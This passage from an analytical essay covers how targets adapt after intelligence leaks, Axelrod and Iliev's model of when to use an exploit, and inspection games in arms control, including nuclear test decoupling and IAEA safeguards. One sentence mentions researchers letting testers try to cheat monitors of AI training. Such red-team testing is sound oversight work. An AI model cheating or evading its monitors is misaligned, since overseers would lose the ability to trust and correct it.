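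The warnings of 2010 may have been reasonable even though no deaths are known, because the military acted on them. A Navy admiral described a nine-month operation to notify Afghans at risk, according to Courthouse News' *U.S. Had to Help Afghans Manning Left Vulnerable, Witness Testifies*. Some of those people might have died without a warning. Officials didn't reach others because they couldn't find them or feared that a visit would draw attention to them.

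Kromberg's declaration gives the fullest official account of what happened to people whose names appeared in the cables. The State Department decided that well over 100 were at risk, and about 50 asked for and received American help. Some fled their countries, losing jobs or property. Others disappeared, but Kromberg conceded that the United States could not prove that WikiLeaks was the cause. The evidence was stronger for one arrest, because a news organisation close to that country's government said the arrest was based partly on the cables.

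Assange pleaded guilty in June 2024. The judge said the government had identified no personal victim, and she inferred that the publication had caused no known physical injury (The New Daily, 2024). This is compatible with Kromberg's account, since exile is a serious harm but not a physical injury. According to The Courier, the judge also said she would have been less inclined to accept the plea deal soon after the leak, when the consequences were still unknown.

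In one of the Manning reviews, a Pentagon organisation that worked against roadside bombs studied 111,000 leaked records on them. BuzzFeed News' *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports* quotes its conclusion that insurgents would adapt their tactics to what they had learned about coalition forces. The Pentagon hasn't published an answer on whether they did. It would be hard to find out, since bomb-makers in both wars changed their methods constantly and could see for themselves which bombs were failing.

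### The Snowden reviews

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, led a similar review after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. In an assessment that December, the DIA called the scope of the compromised knowledge about American intelligence capabilities "staggering". It withheld most of the 39 pages when it released the document.

Sanchez (2014), in *The Pentagon report on Snowden's 'grave' threat is gravely overblown*, pointed out that the DIA's assessment covered other defence material that Snowden might have copied, whether or not anyone else had seen it, rather than the widely reported NSA programmes. The DIA predicted a "grave" impact on national defence, but Sanchez suspected that this followed largely from the definition of a secret. Officials are supposed to mark a document top secret only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause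 "exceptionally grave damage". If assessors take the markings at face value, they will judge any large theft of top-secret papers to be disastrous before looking for any effects.

It is also unclear how much Snowden copied. The House Intelligence Committee put the number at nearly 1.5 million documents, not counting 374,000 blank ones. Sanchez cited the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who had access to the collection and described it as tens of thousands of documents. Barton Gellman, another journalist who received documents from Snowden, wrote for The Century Foundation that the heads of the DIA and the NSA had admitted to some guesswork. The DIA's director said "we assume that he took" everything he could reach.

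The House committee's 2016 report describes two official reviews that used different methods. In one, the Pentagon examined all 1.5 million documents to find the "maximum extent" of the possible damage, and by June 2016 it had identified 13 high-risk issues. In its highlights from the report, the committee describes the danger as conditional, saying American troops would be at greater risk in a future war if Russia or China had the information.

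The intelligence agencies sorted the documents Snowden took into three groups: those the press had used, those he had probably collected along with them, and the rest. They concentrated on the first group, which was less than 0.1 percent of the total. The committee complained that this could not fully account for the damage, and it is right if Russia or China has the rest. But the published documents are the better place to look for what adversaries did, because every foreign intelligence service certainly had them.

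The committee concluded that even those documents had done "massive damage". Censors removed nearly all of its examples, along with an estimate of what the NSA and the CIA would spend in 2016 and 2017 to rebuild their signals intelligence. That estimate left out spending in other years and the cost of strained relations with companies and foreign partners. Nobody had calculated a total for all the agencies.

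Gellman accused the committee of several factual errors, mostly about Snowden's education and career. Those errors cast doubt on the committee's care but don't show that it was wrong about the damage. He also asked whether it counts as damage when Google and Yahoo encrypt the links between their data centres. It does for an agency that was tapping those links, but the companies' customers, including many Americans, benefited from the same change, and a damage assessment doesn't count that benefit.

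The NSA lost some access because of Snowden's disclosures, as the encrypted links show. The public can't tell whether the total loss was "massive", or whether Russia or China got the unpublished documents.

### The Teixeira leak

Even less is public about the case of Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who posted classified documents on Discord, a chat service. Many were about the war in Ukraine. Some showed that American agencies had penetrated Russia's military and intelligence services deeply enough to learn of strikes in advance. This might have helped Russian security officers work out which communications were unsafe.

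It is hard to say when Russia learned this. Teixeira had been sharing secrets with a small online group since 2022 and was posting photographs of documents by early 2023. The pictures spread to other groups and reached Russian-language channels in early April, shortly before *The New York Times* reported the leak. Someone had crudely altered at least one to reduce the number of Russian dead, and some pro-Russian commentators suspected an American trick. Russian intelligence might therefore have had the documents months before April, or might have got them only in April and hesitated to believe them.

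On 13 April 2023, the day the FBI arrested Teixeira, President Biden said he knew of nothing current in the leaked documents that was "of great consequence". Prosecutors later called the crime one of the most consequential violations of the Espionage Act in American history, and a judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in November 2024. The government doesn't seem to have published a damage assessment that would show who was closer to the truth, and there is no good public evidence that Russia changed its communications because of the leak.

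### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Most official statements about damage come from people with a reason to understate or overstate it. Biden, for example, had allies to reassure in April 2023, and the prosecutors wanted a long sentence.

The clearest example is the diplomatic cables that Manning leaked. Reuters' *WikiLeaks has done substantial damage* (2010) quoted a senior American diplomat in December 2010 as saying "we're almost out of business", because nobody wanted to talk to Americans any more. A few weeks later, Reuters' *U.S. officials privately say WikiLeaks damage limited* (2011) reported that internal reviews had found limited damage. A congressional official who knew about the reviews said the administration had felt compelled to claim serious harm in public to support its legal efforts against WikiLeaks and the leakers. CBS News repeated another official's summary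 of a State Department briefing, "embarrassing but not damaging". Gates had said much the same in public in November 2010, so not everyone in the administration exaggerated the harm.

Politicians can use a secret assessment selectively. According to emptywheel's *Congressional Priorities for Defense Intelligence Agency* (2015), the government gave members of Congress talking points about the damage from Snowden's leaks, and these soon reached the press. Some members had stressed in briefings that they wanted to discredit him. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the House committee released the summary of its report in September 2016, the same week its members urged President Obama not to pardon Snowden.

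Agencies also have a financial interest in reporting a large loss, because it helps justify a large budget for new collection. A leak can be a convenient excuse for a failure that had other causes. When the government lost access to bin Laden's phone calls, for example, officials could more easily blame a newspaper than a missile strike their own government had ordered.

Officials have equally good reasons to play down a loss. An agency may want to avoid embarrassment over poor security, and under Directive 732 its own head may be in charge of the damage study. Foreign partners may stop sharing secrets with a service that keeps losing them, and under the directive, agencies should not normally tell those partners about the security weaknesses behind a leak. President Carter's officials needed senators to believe that the KH-11 was still good enough to verify an arms treaty. An agency might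 also deny a loss to avoid telling the adversary that a countermeasure has worked.

Critics of the agencies also have a stake in the answer. Gellman acknowledged that his own stories were among the disclosures the House committee was condemning. He and Sanchez also had to argue from documents with most of the evidence removed, so they could show that officials hadn't proved their case, but they couldn't show that the damage was small.

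### Assuming the worst

An agency can't wait for proof before responding to a leak. Suppose a naval courier loses a set of codebooks in a foreign port, and the navy thinks there is a 10% chance that an enemy copied them. New codebooks cost $20 million. If the enemy can read the old ones, the navy expects to lose $1 billion worth of ships. Keeping the old codebooks therefore has an expected cost of $100 million (10% of $1 billion), so the navy should replace them.

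The codebooks are probably still safe. A historian who concluded from the replacement order that the enemy had broken the navy's codes would be wrong nine times out of ten.

The Pentagon had similar reasons to check all 1.5 million documents that it believed Snowden had taken. If Russia might have a copy of an American war plan, commanders should consider changing the plan, even if Snowden never opened the file. They can use the 13 high-risk issues to decide what to review first, but those issues show only what Russia or China could have done with the documents.

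## What decides how fast a watched party adapts?

In the table below, the lag runs from the day the watched party got the information. For leaked hacking tools, the watched party is the company that could repair the flaw. The last column gives a rough judgement of how likely it is that the compromise caused the countermeasure.

| Case | Compromise | First known countermeasure | Lag | Confidence in the cause |
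|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway story | 7 June 1942 | New Japanese codebooks, mid-August 1942 | About 10 weeks | Very low |
| Weisband and Soviet ciphers | Uncertain | New Soviet ciphers during 1948 | Unknown | Moderate |
| Berlin tunnel | January 1954 | Soviet troops break in, April 1956 | 27 months | High |
| Story on Soviet countdowns | January 1958 | Shorter countdowns, date unknown | Unknown | Moderate |
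| Rhyolite | April 1975 | Wider encryption of telemetry, about mid-1977 | About 2 years, but encryption began by 1974 | Low |
| KH-11 manual | 23 February 1978 | Weapons moved during passes, by November 1978 | 9 months at most | Fairly high |
| Okhotsk cable tap | 15 January 1980 | Removal of the tap, 1981 | 1 to 2 years | High |
| Pokhran photograph | December 1995 | Routine for hiding test preparations, by spring 1998 | Under 2½ years | Moderate |
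| Bin Laden's phone | 17 or 21 August 1998 | End of calls, August or October 1998 | Days to 7 weeks | Low |
| Al-Qaeda messages | 2 to 4 August 2013 | Less use of the channel, by late September 2013 | Under 8 weeks | Moderate |
| Tap on Yahoo's links | 30 October 2013 | Encrypted links, March 2014 | 5 months | High |
| Shadow Brokers' Cisco exploit | 13 August 2016 | First patches, late August 2016 | Under 2 weeks | Very high |
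| EternalBlue | NSA's apparent warning to Microsoft, date unknown | Patch, 14 March 2017 | Unknown, but a month before publication | High |
| Vault 7 and Cisco switches | 7 March 2017 | Advice to turn off a feature, 17 March 2017 | 10 days | Very high |
| Operation Triangulation | June 2023 | Apple's first patch, June 2023 | About 3 weeks | High |

The fastest responses with a clear cause came from Cisco and Apple, which were repairing their own products. The slowest came from governments that had learned a secret from a spy or a diplomat. Publicity may speed up adaptation, but the software leaks are also more recent than the spy cases, and a company can write a patch much faster than a navy can search a seabed. Press leaks about older methods could help separate these explanations, but in most of those cases the cause of the response is in doubt.

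### Testing the explanations

Precise information seems to help a watched party adapt much faster. The best comparison is between two leaks about the same method. The Okhotsk tap lasted about six years after *The New York Times* reported in 1975 that American submarines were tapping Soviet cables, but less than two years after Pelton told the KGB which sea to search.

Precise information is also easier to believe, at least if the watched party can check it. Cisco's engineers could run a published exploit against their own equipment and see whether it worked. The KGB could check Pelton's story only by sending a ship. Japan's navy would have had to infer from a newspaper's list of ships that the Americans were reading its code, and it apparently never did. It probably did so little because it trusted the code.

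How much work a countermeasure takes depends heavily on what the watched party already has in place. Google and Yahoo learned of the same tap from the same article and needed the same remedy, but Google had already approved the work and finished about four months before Yahoo. The Soviet Union could likewise hide from the KH-11 with trackers and drills it already had for other satellites.

A countermeasure is also more worthwhile if the watcher can't easily change the method. In October 1985, officials said that the satellite still matched the manual (Lardner, 1985, *Satellite Unchanged From Manual Bought by Soviets, U.S. Officials Say*), so a routine that Soviet troops had adopted in 1978 would still have been useful seven years later. A patch against the Coruna kit gave protection for a much shorter time, because the kit's developers had new exploits within about half a year.

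Whether the watched object can move affects what a party hides more than how soon it acts. After reading the manual, Soviet forces could drive an SS-20 out of view, but they could only close a silo's doors. Mobility matters mainly for surveillance by camera. For intercepted communications, the equivalent is having another channel to switch to, as al-Qaeda's operatives in Yemen apparently did.

The number of people who must change their habits hardly affects the lags in the table, because each lag is measured only up to the first countermeasure, but it does affect how much the watcher can still collect afterwards. Microsoft had a patch for EternalBlue ready before the leak, yet more than a million machines were still vulnerable two years later. India, by contrast, had to train only a small crew at one site.

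Some long lags may simply mean that the watched party had nothing new to hide. When India wasn't preparing a nuclear test, it had no preparations to conceal. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Soviet Union heavily encrypted two missile tests in 1978, but reports of sustained encryption date from 1981, six years after Boyce and Lee's first sale. The Soviets then hid data from three new missiles, and reports of the encrypted share of the telemetry range from 30% to 98%. FAS adds that the United States had encrypted data from some of its own missile tests, so a government could get the idea without a spy.

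The need to protect a source can outweigh every other factor. The KGB left the Berlin tunnel alone for more than two years to protect George Blake, although it could easily have cut the cables. This is the only case that clearly shows such a delay. By contrast, the Soviet Union apparently accepted the risk to its source Weisband when it changed its ciphers in 1948.

The cases best support the idea that a watched party adapts faster when it has precise information it can check, and when it has a countermeasure nearly ready. There is good evidence that protecting a source slows a response, but it comes from one case.

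### Why famous cases mislead

A compromise often becomes famous because the watched party reacted to it. Officials complain about a newspaper story when a target stops communicating after it, but they have little reason to mention a story that had no effect.

Suppose 100 collection methods leak to the press and the targets of 20 respond within a year. Officials complain publicly about 15 of those 20, while only 5 of the other 80 cases become known. A historian who collects all 20 known cases will find a quick response in 15 of them and estimate a rate of 75%, when the true rate is 20%.

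Secret betrayals can produce the opposite error, making adaptation look slower than it was. The ships over the Okhotsk tap in 1981, for instance, may have come after quieter countermeasures that no satellite could see. A successful deception leaves even less trace, because it works only while the watcher fails to notice it. The public record also leaves out spies whom nobody has caught. The recorded lags for betrayed methods are therefore probably too long on average, and press leaks probably look more harmful than they usually are.

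The software cases are the best documented because software companies announce and date their patches. That shouldn't give them more weight in predicting how a government would respond to a satellite or a cable tap.

### When to use a method that may not survive

A watcher who expects targets to adapt has to decide when a method is worth risking. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this decision for tools that break into computers, using a model based on Axelrod's 1979 work on when to spring a surprise. They compare it to deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy. Handlers who use the agent too early waste him on something minor, but if they wait too long, the enemy may find him out first.

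The model has four main quantities:

- Stakes: what the owner would gain by using the tool this year. The owner knows this year's stakes, but for future years knows only how likely each level is.
- Threshold: the lowest stakes at which the owner will use the tool.
- Stealth (*S*): the chance that the tool will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence (*P*): the chance that the tool will still work next year if the owner holds it back.

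A gain next year is also worth less than the same gain today. Axelrod and Iliev multiply it by a discount factor *w* of 0.9. If *p* is the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold, and *G* is the average gain when they do, the value *V* of owning the tool is

*V* = *p*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*

The first part covers years when the owner uses the tool, and the second covers years when the owner waits. Solving for *V* gives

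*V* = *pG* ÷ [1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)]

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. Persistence is 0.8, and using the tool halves its chance of surviving the year, so stealth is 0.4. With a threshold of 4, the owner uses the tool in half the years, for an average gain of 5 each time. The top of the fraction is 2.5 and the bottom is 1 − 0.72 + 0.18, or 0.46, so the tool is worth 5.43. With a threshold of 3, the owner uses it in two thirds of the years, for an average gain of 4.5 each time, and the tool is worth 3 ÷ 0.52, or 5.77.

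The next table gives the tool's value for each threshold at three levels of persistence. Stealth is always half of persistence.

| Threshold | Value if *P* = 0.2 | Value if *P* = 0.8 | Value if *P* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3.72 | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 3.41 | 5.77 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.89 | 5.43 | 7.69 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

The best threshold is 4 if the tool is certain to survive being held back, 3 if its chance of surviving is 0.8, and 1 if that chance is 0.2. An owner who expects to lose the tool soon anyway should use it for almost anything.

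In a single year, using the tool yields the current stakes plus *wSV*, and waiting yields *wPV*, so the owner should use the tool whenever the stakes exceed *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. With persistence at 0.8, this threshold is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so stakes of 3 justify using the tool and stakes of 2 fall just short. With persistence at 0.2, the threshold is only about 0.35.

Higher stealth also lowers the threshold. If persistence stays at 0.8 and stealth rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1, because the owner will probably be able to use the tool again. Rare but very high stakes have the opposite effect. If the six levels of stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an owner with the original stealth and persistence should wait for 8, the fourth level, rather than the third. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders that a country that sees few attacks in quiet times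 may still be vulnerable, because its rivals may be saving their best tools for a crisis.

They apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The worm relied on four zero-days, any of which someone might have found and fixed, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers hid it well enough that it went undetected for 17 months. Under the model, such a tool is best used early, and the attackers seem to have used it early.

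They think China did the opposite of what would be best under the model. In September 2010, China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. Japan released him within three days, but other countries then invested in their own production, so China couldn't use the same threat again. China might have been able to keep the threat for years if it had saved it for something more important.

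These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth and persistence after they knew the outcomes. They also suggest that China's routine hacking when stakes are modest might reflect either low persistence or high stealth. With so much freedom in choosing these values, the model can explain almost any timing.

It also fits cameras and cable taps less well than exploits, since a satellite can take pictures every day without revealing anything. For these methods, the risky step is usually acting on the intelligence, as the United States did when it showed India the photograph of Pokhran.

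A leak sharply reduces persistence, so under the model, the owner of a stolen exploit should use it immediately. The NSA apparently warned Microsoft about EternalBlue instead. Its main concern was probably the harm that others could do with a copy, which the equation does not include.

Persistence also falls when more people look for flaws. RAND's estimate that outsiders find 5.7% of stockpiled flaws in a year implies a persistence of about 0.94, while Harvard's estimate of 15% to 20% implies 0.80 to 0.85. AI systems that find flaws easily should lower persistence further. If the model is right, states will use their exploits sooner and for smaller gains.

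### Revealing a capability on purpose

A state may also want a rival to know about a secret capability, for example to deter an attack. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) study capabilities that depend on a weakness the rival hasn't noticed. They argue that in a long peacetime competition, a state can sometimes gain more by revealing such a capability than by hiding it.

In their account, the decision to reveal a capability depends mostly on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how quickly the rival could respond. In the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long says a state can safely reveal a capability if it has substitutes and the rival would need a long time to fix the weakness. He says it should keep a unique capability that the rival could easily counter as one of its "deepest, darkest" secrets.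 He admits the answer is less clear when a capability is unique but hard to counter, or replaceable but easy to counter. The KH-11 is also hard to classify, because the Soviets could quickly hide a mobile missile from it but not a submarine under construction.

Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) describes one case where adapting would have been hard and another where it would have been fairly easy. After Soviet forces shot down Korean Airlines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying. Green and Long infer that officials were willing to do this because the United States had other sources, and because changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for a Soviet service that tended to resist reform. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States was also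 developing a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command systems. Washington kept it secret, and Green and Long infer that this was because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

The evidence on submarines is better. In the 1960s the United States secretly became very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and John Walker's spy ring revealed this to Moscow. Long says the Soviets then built much longer-range missiles so their submarines could stay near home, protected by their own forces. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, agrees that improving Western methods encouraged this move, but adds that Soviet leaders had long preferred a defensive posture and that better missiles finally allowed it. Walker may therefore have hastened a change the Soviets already wanted.

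By the 1980s the United States could track Soviet submarines again, and its admirals said so openly to Congress. They were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter ones even after hearing this. A former American policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow a mountain too high to climb.

Long is more doubtful about revealing a capability in a crisis, because the rival may back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. In a major war, he expects states to simply use what they have.

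A state can try to avoid the choice by revealing what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that the technology was real but fed them false details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of an effective Soviet countermeasure. This is weak evidence that the deception worked, since stealth would have been hard to counter even with accurate information. A rival may also dismiss a claim that comes without proof.

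Keeping a capability very secret also has drawbacks. Holmes points out that forces can't practise properly with a weapon they have to hide, so it may fail when they need it. Green and Long add that players in classified war games sometimes hear only that a secret capability exists and will work. One American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust".

### Rivals who adapt to suspicion alone

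Secrecy is worth less if rivals adapt without learning anything definite. Long concedes that the Soviets might eventually have made their submarines harder to track without Walker's help. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* treats such adaptation as an opportunity, since a state can provoke its rivals into paying for defences against something they only partly understand.

Some watched parties acted on suspicion. The Soviet Union began its nationwide programme to control radio emissions years before Boyce and Lee sold anything, and Google approved encryption between its data centres before it knew of the tap. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, such precautions lower the persistence of a method even if nobody has leaked it, and that is a reason to use or reveal the method sooner.

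But suspicion did little to protect the Soviet cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, or Soviet equipment beneath the KH-11 while Moscow still misunderstood the satellite. Each government knew that the other spied from orbit and at sea. Suspicion probably helps more when a party can apply the countermeasure everywhere. Google could encrypt all its links without knowing which one the NSA had tapped, but the Soviet navy couldn't keep divers on every mile of every cable.

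## Which monitoring methods keep working after they are known?

The encryption that companies adopted after Snowden's disclosures mostly uses published methods, which NSA staff can study. It still protects the traffic because the NSA doesn't have the keys.

Kerckhoffs's principle, set out by the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, is that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". An army can replace a stolen key in a day but may need years to replace a cipher machine, so it makes sense to rely only on the secrecy of the key. A former NSA official told the computer scientist Steven Bellovin that his colleagues at the agency routinely assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

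A monitoring method can keep working after it is known if part of it stays secret, like the key to a cipher. Suppose a treaty lets inspectors visit five of a country's 40 warehouses each year. The country may know the rules and how every instrument works, but not which five warehouses the inspectors will choose or when they will come. Similarly, if a sensor signs each reading with a hidden cryptographic key, the country can't substitute false readings without extracting the key.

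The date and place of an inspection are easier to guess or discover than a cipher key. A modern cipher key has more possible values than anyone could try, whereas an inspector has only 365 days to choose from, and the owner may hear about the inspector's hotel booking. Avenhaus (2004) gives an example in *Applications of Inspection Games*. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport were recovering only about half their cost in fines. The city was checking passengers about as often as Avenhaus's model recommends, and at that rate the fines should have covered the cost. According to Avenhaus, one reason they didn't was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

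### How often do inspectors have to come?

Suppose a violator gains *G* if nobody detects the violation and loses *L* if someone does. Let *p* be the probability of an inspection and *d* the probability that an inspection detects the violation. The violator's expected gain is then

(1 − *pd*)*G* − *pdL* = *G* − *pd*(*G* + *L*)

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

*pd* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

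Avenhaus derives the same condition for arms-control treaties. With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the right-hand side is 0.1. If an inspection detects 80% of violations, the inspection probability has to exceed 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125. If the violator learns how the instruments work and halves the detection rate to 40%, the inspection probability has to exceed 0.25. In the warehouse example, the inspectors would need to visit about ten warehouses a year instead of about five, so monitoring would take more work but could continue.

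If the violator could cut the chance of detection during an inspection to 0.08, no number of visits would be enough, because the chance of being caught would be below 0.1 even if an inspection were certain to happen. So it is worth testing how well a method detects someone who knows how it works. The only good way is to give testers the details and let them try to cheat, as researchers have begun to do with monitors of AI training.

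A harsher penalty can also make up for lost detection. With detection at 0.4 and the inspection rate still at 0.125, cheating isn't worthwhile if *L* exceeds 19. But someone has to impose the penalty, and a government that badly wants a nuclear weapon may value it far more than it fears other countries' response. If *G* is 9 and *L* is 1, the chance of being caught has to exceed 0.9 to deter cheating.

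Inspectors can sometimes do better by announcing their plan. Real instruments raise false alarms, which harm both sides. If a state always complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, so the inspectors would do better not to inspect. But then the state could cheat safely. Avenhaus shows that the inspectors can avoid this problem by publicly committing to inspect, with instruments just sensitive enough to deter cheating.

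A similar result holds for a series of inspections. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) finds that if the inspector commits to a randomised schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. But the party can count the inspections and knows when none are left. If a treaty allows three a year and the third takes place in August, the party has four months in which to cheat. Drawing lots every month to decide whether to inspect, with no fixed total, would avoid this.

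Inspectors with one team and two sites also have to decide whether to split the team. Suppose the whole team would find a violation with probability 0.8 and half the team with probability 0.2. Splitting the team gives a 0.2 chance of detection at each site, while sending everyone to a site chosen by coin toss gives 0.4. If half the team would succeed with probability 0.6, splitting is better, and the inspectors don't need to keep any part of the plan secret. The general rule, from *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, is to concentrate on one randomly chosen party when extra effort brings increasing returns and to spread the effort when returns diminish.

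### The test-ban network

Almost nothing about the monitoring network of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is secret. Its stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and they sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. The *International Monitoring System Map* from CTBTO, the organisation that operates the network, shows the planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories, in 89 countries. According to CTBTO (2026), more than 90% of them are running, and every government that has signed the treaty can get the raw data. A government planning a secret test can therefore look up the nearest station and see how well it records small earthquakes.

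The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. This is good evidence that it works, but not that it can catch a state carefully hiding a test, because North Korea announced its tests and made little effort to disguise them. Even so, the stations found no radioactive gas from the 2009 test, and they found gas from the 2013 test only after 55 days. Two days after its tests of 11 May 1998, India announced two more, both well under a kiloton. Seismologists found no sign of them, though the network was then far from complete.

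In a February 2026 statement, the CTBTO put its monitoring network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. A country could set off a smaller explosion or try to make a larger one look small.

The best-known way to weaken the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test, called decoupling, has been public since 1959. If a bomb goes off in a large underground cavity, most of its energy raises the pressure of the gas inside instead of crushing and melting rock, so the seismic waves are much weaker. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) describes a 1966 American test in which a 380-ton nuclear explosion in a Mississippi salt cavity produced waves about 70 times weaker than normal. At that ratio, a 1-kiloton test would look like one of about 14 tons.

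The Soviet Union got a much worse result in 1976, when it set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity 74 metres across at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. Computer models fitted to the American test give a 50- to 65-fold reduction in the seismic signal for this explosion. The actual reduction was 12- to 15-fold, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. A government planning to cheat today would have little more than these two results to go on. Even if it knew where the stations were, it wouldn't know how its own cavity would behave, and it couldn't test one without risking detection. Digging the cavity would also be a large project that satellites might notice.

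The National Academies (2012) concluded that a country hiding a nuclear test in most of the northern continents would have to keep it below 1 kiloton, even with full decoupling, to limit the chance of detection by the monitoring network to 10%. Its summary adds that tests this small could still help a country develop less advanced weapons.

Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports a claim by Christopher Yeaw, an American official, that China used decoupling to hide a test on 22 June 2020. A network station in Kazakhstan recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. CTBTO said they were far too small to establish the cause from those data alone. Yeaw gave the magnitude as about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. On the National Research Council's figures for Azgir, that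 could be a fully decoupled test of about 2 kilotons or an ordinary explosion of about 30 tons. These estimates are rough because China's test site at Lop Nur has no thick salt, so the cavity would have to be in other rock.

China called the accusation "entirely unfounded". CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no indicators of a test on that date. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site only after it enters into force, and nine of the states that must ratify it first, including China and the United States, have not. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the network failed to detect a test or no test took place.

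Monitoring parties are still improving their detection methods. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to collect data for detecting decoupled nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026).

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A government declares what material it has and where, and inspectors count, weigh and sample the material to check the declaration. The agency publishes the amounts it treats as roughly enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

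Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and seals. One seal it has used for decades is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Inspectors record the random scratches inside the cap before attaching it and check them again after removing it. A plant owner who knows all this still can't open the seal and replace it with a convincing copy, because the copy would need the same scratches.

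Material accounting is limited by measurement error, which keeping the method secret would not reduce. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. An owner who took 8 kilograms in small amounts might never create a noticeable discrepancy, so inspectors at such plants also watch the process itself.

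Unannounced visits have worked against an operator who knew they were possible. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors arrived without warning at Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant, and found that the operators had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency. Samples taken the next day contained particles of uranium enriched to 83.7%, close to weapons grade, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran said the higher level was unintended.

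The IAEA's swipe sampling has also worked despite a deliberate countermeasure. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The method was public knowledge by 2003, when Iran spent months keeping inspectors from taking samples at a workshop called Kalaye Electric and renovated the building. The samples inspectors took that August still contained enriched uranium.

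The agency's worst failures happened at places it wasn't checking. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly. They checked only the material Iraq had declared. Iran built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which an Iranian opposition group made public in 2002. Libya's programme came to light mostly because Libya gave it up in 2003. All three governments knew which buildings and materials the inspectors would check, so they could work elsewhere without having to forge a seal. After Iraq, the agency drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but it applies only in countries that accept it.

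### When inspections help an attacker

Governments often refuse such access even when they have nothing forbidden to hide. An inspection that shows whether a base contains banned weapons may also show how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. For an agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces.

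Suppose inspectors need to visit three of a country's 12 missile bases each year to deter cheating, and visits to more than four would reveal how to disable the country's air defences. The two sides can then agree on three or four visits. If the country later learns how the inspectors' instruments work and halves the chance of detecting a violation, the inspectors need six visits, which is more than the country can safely allow. A leak can therefore end an agreement even when the inspectors could easily make the extra visits.

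Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq after 1991. To be sure that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed inspections mainly at the palaces and the security office, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

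Coe and Vaynman think that without this conflict the United States could have satisfied itself that Iraq had disarmed, and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is convincing, but a government already trying to remove Saddam might have gone to war even after learning that he had no weapons.

Other cases show how negotiators got around the problem. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

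In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The START I exchange of telemetry tapes had a similar advantage, since each government knew what it was handing over.

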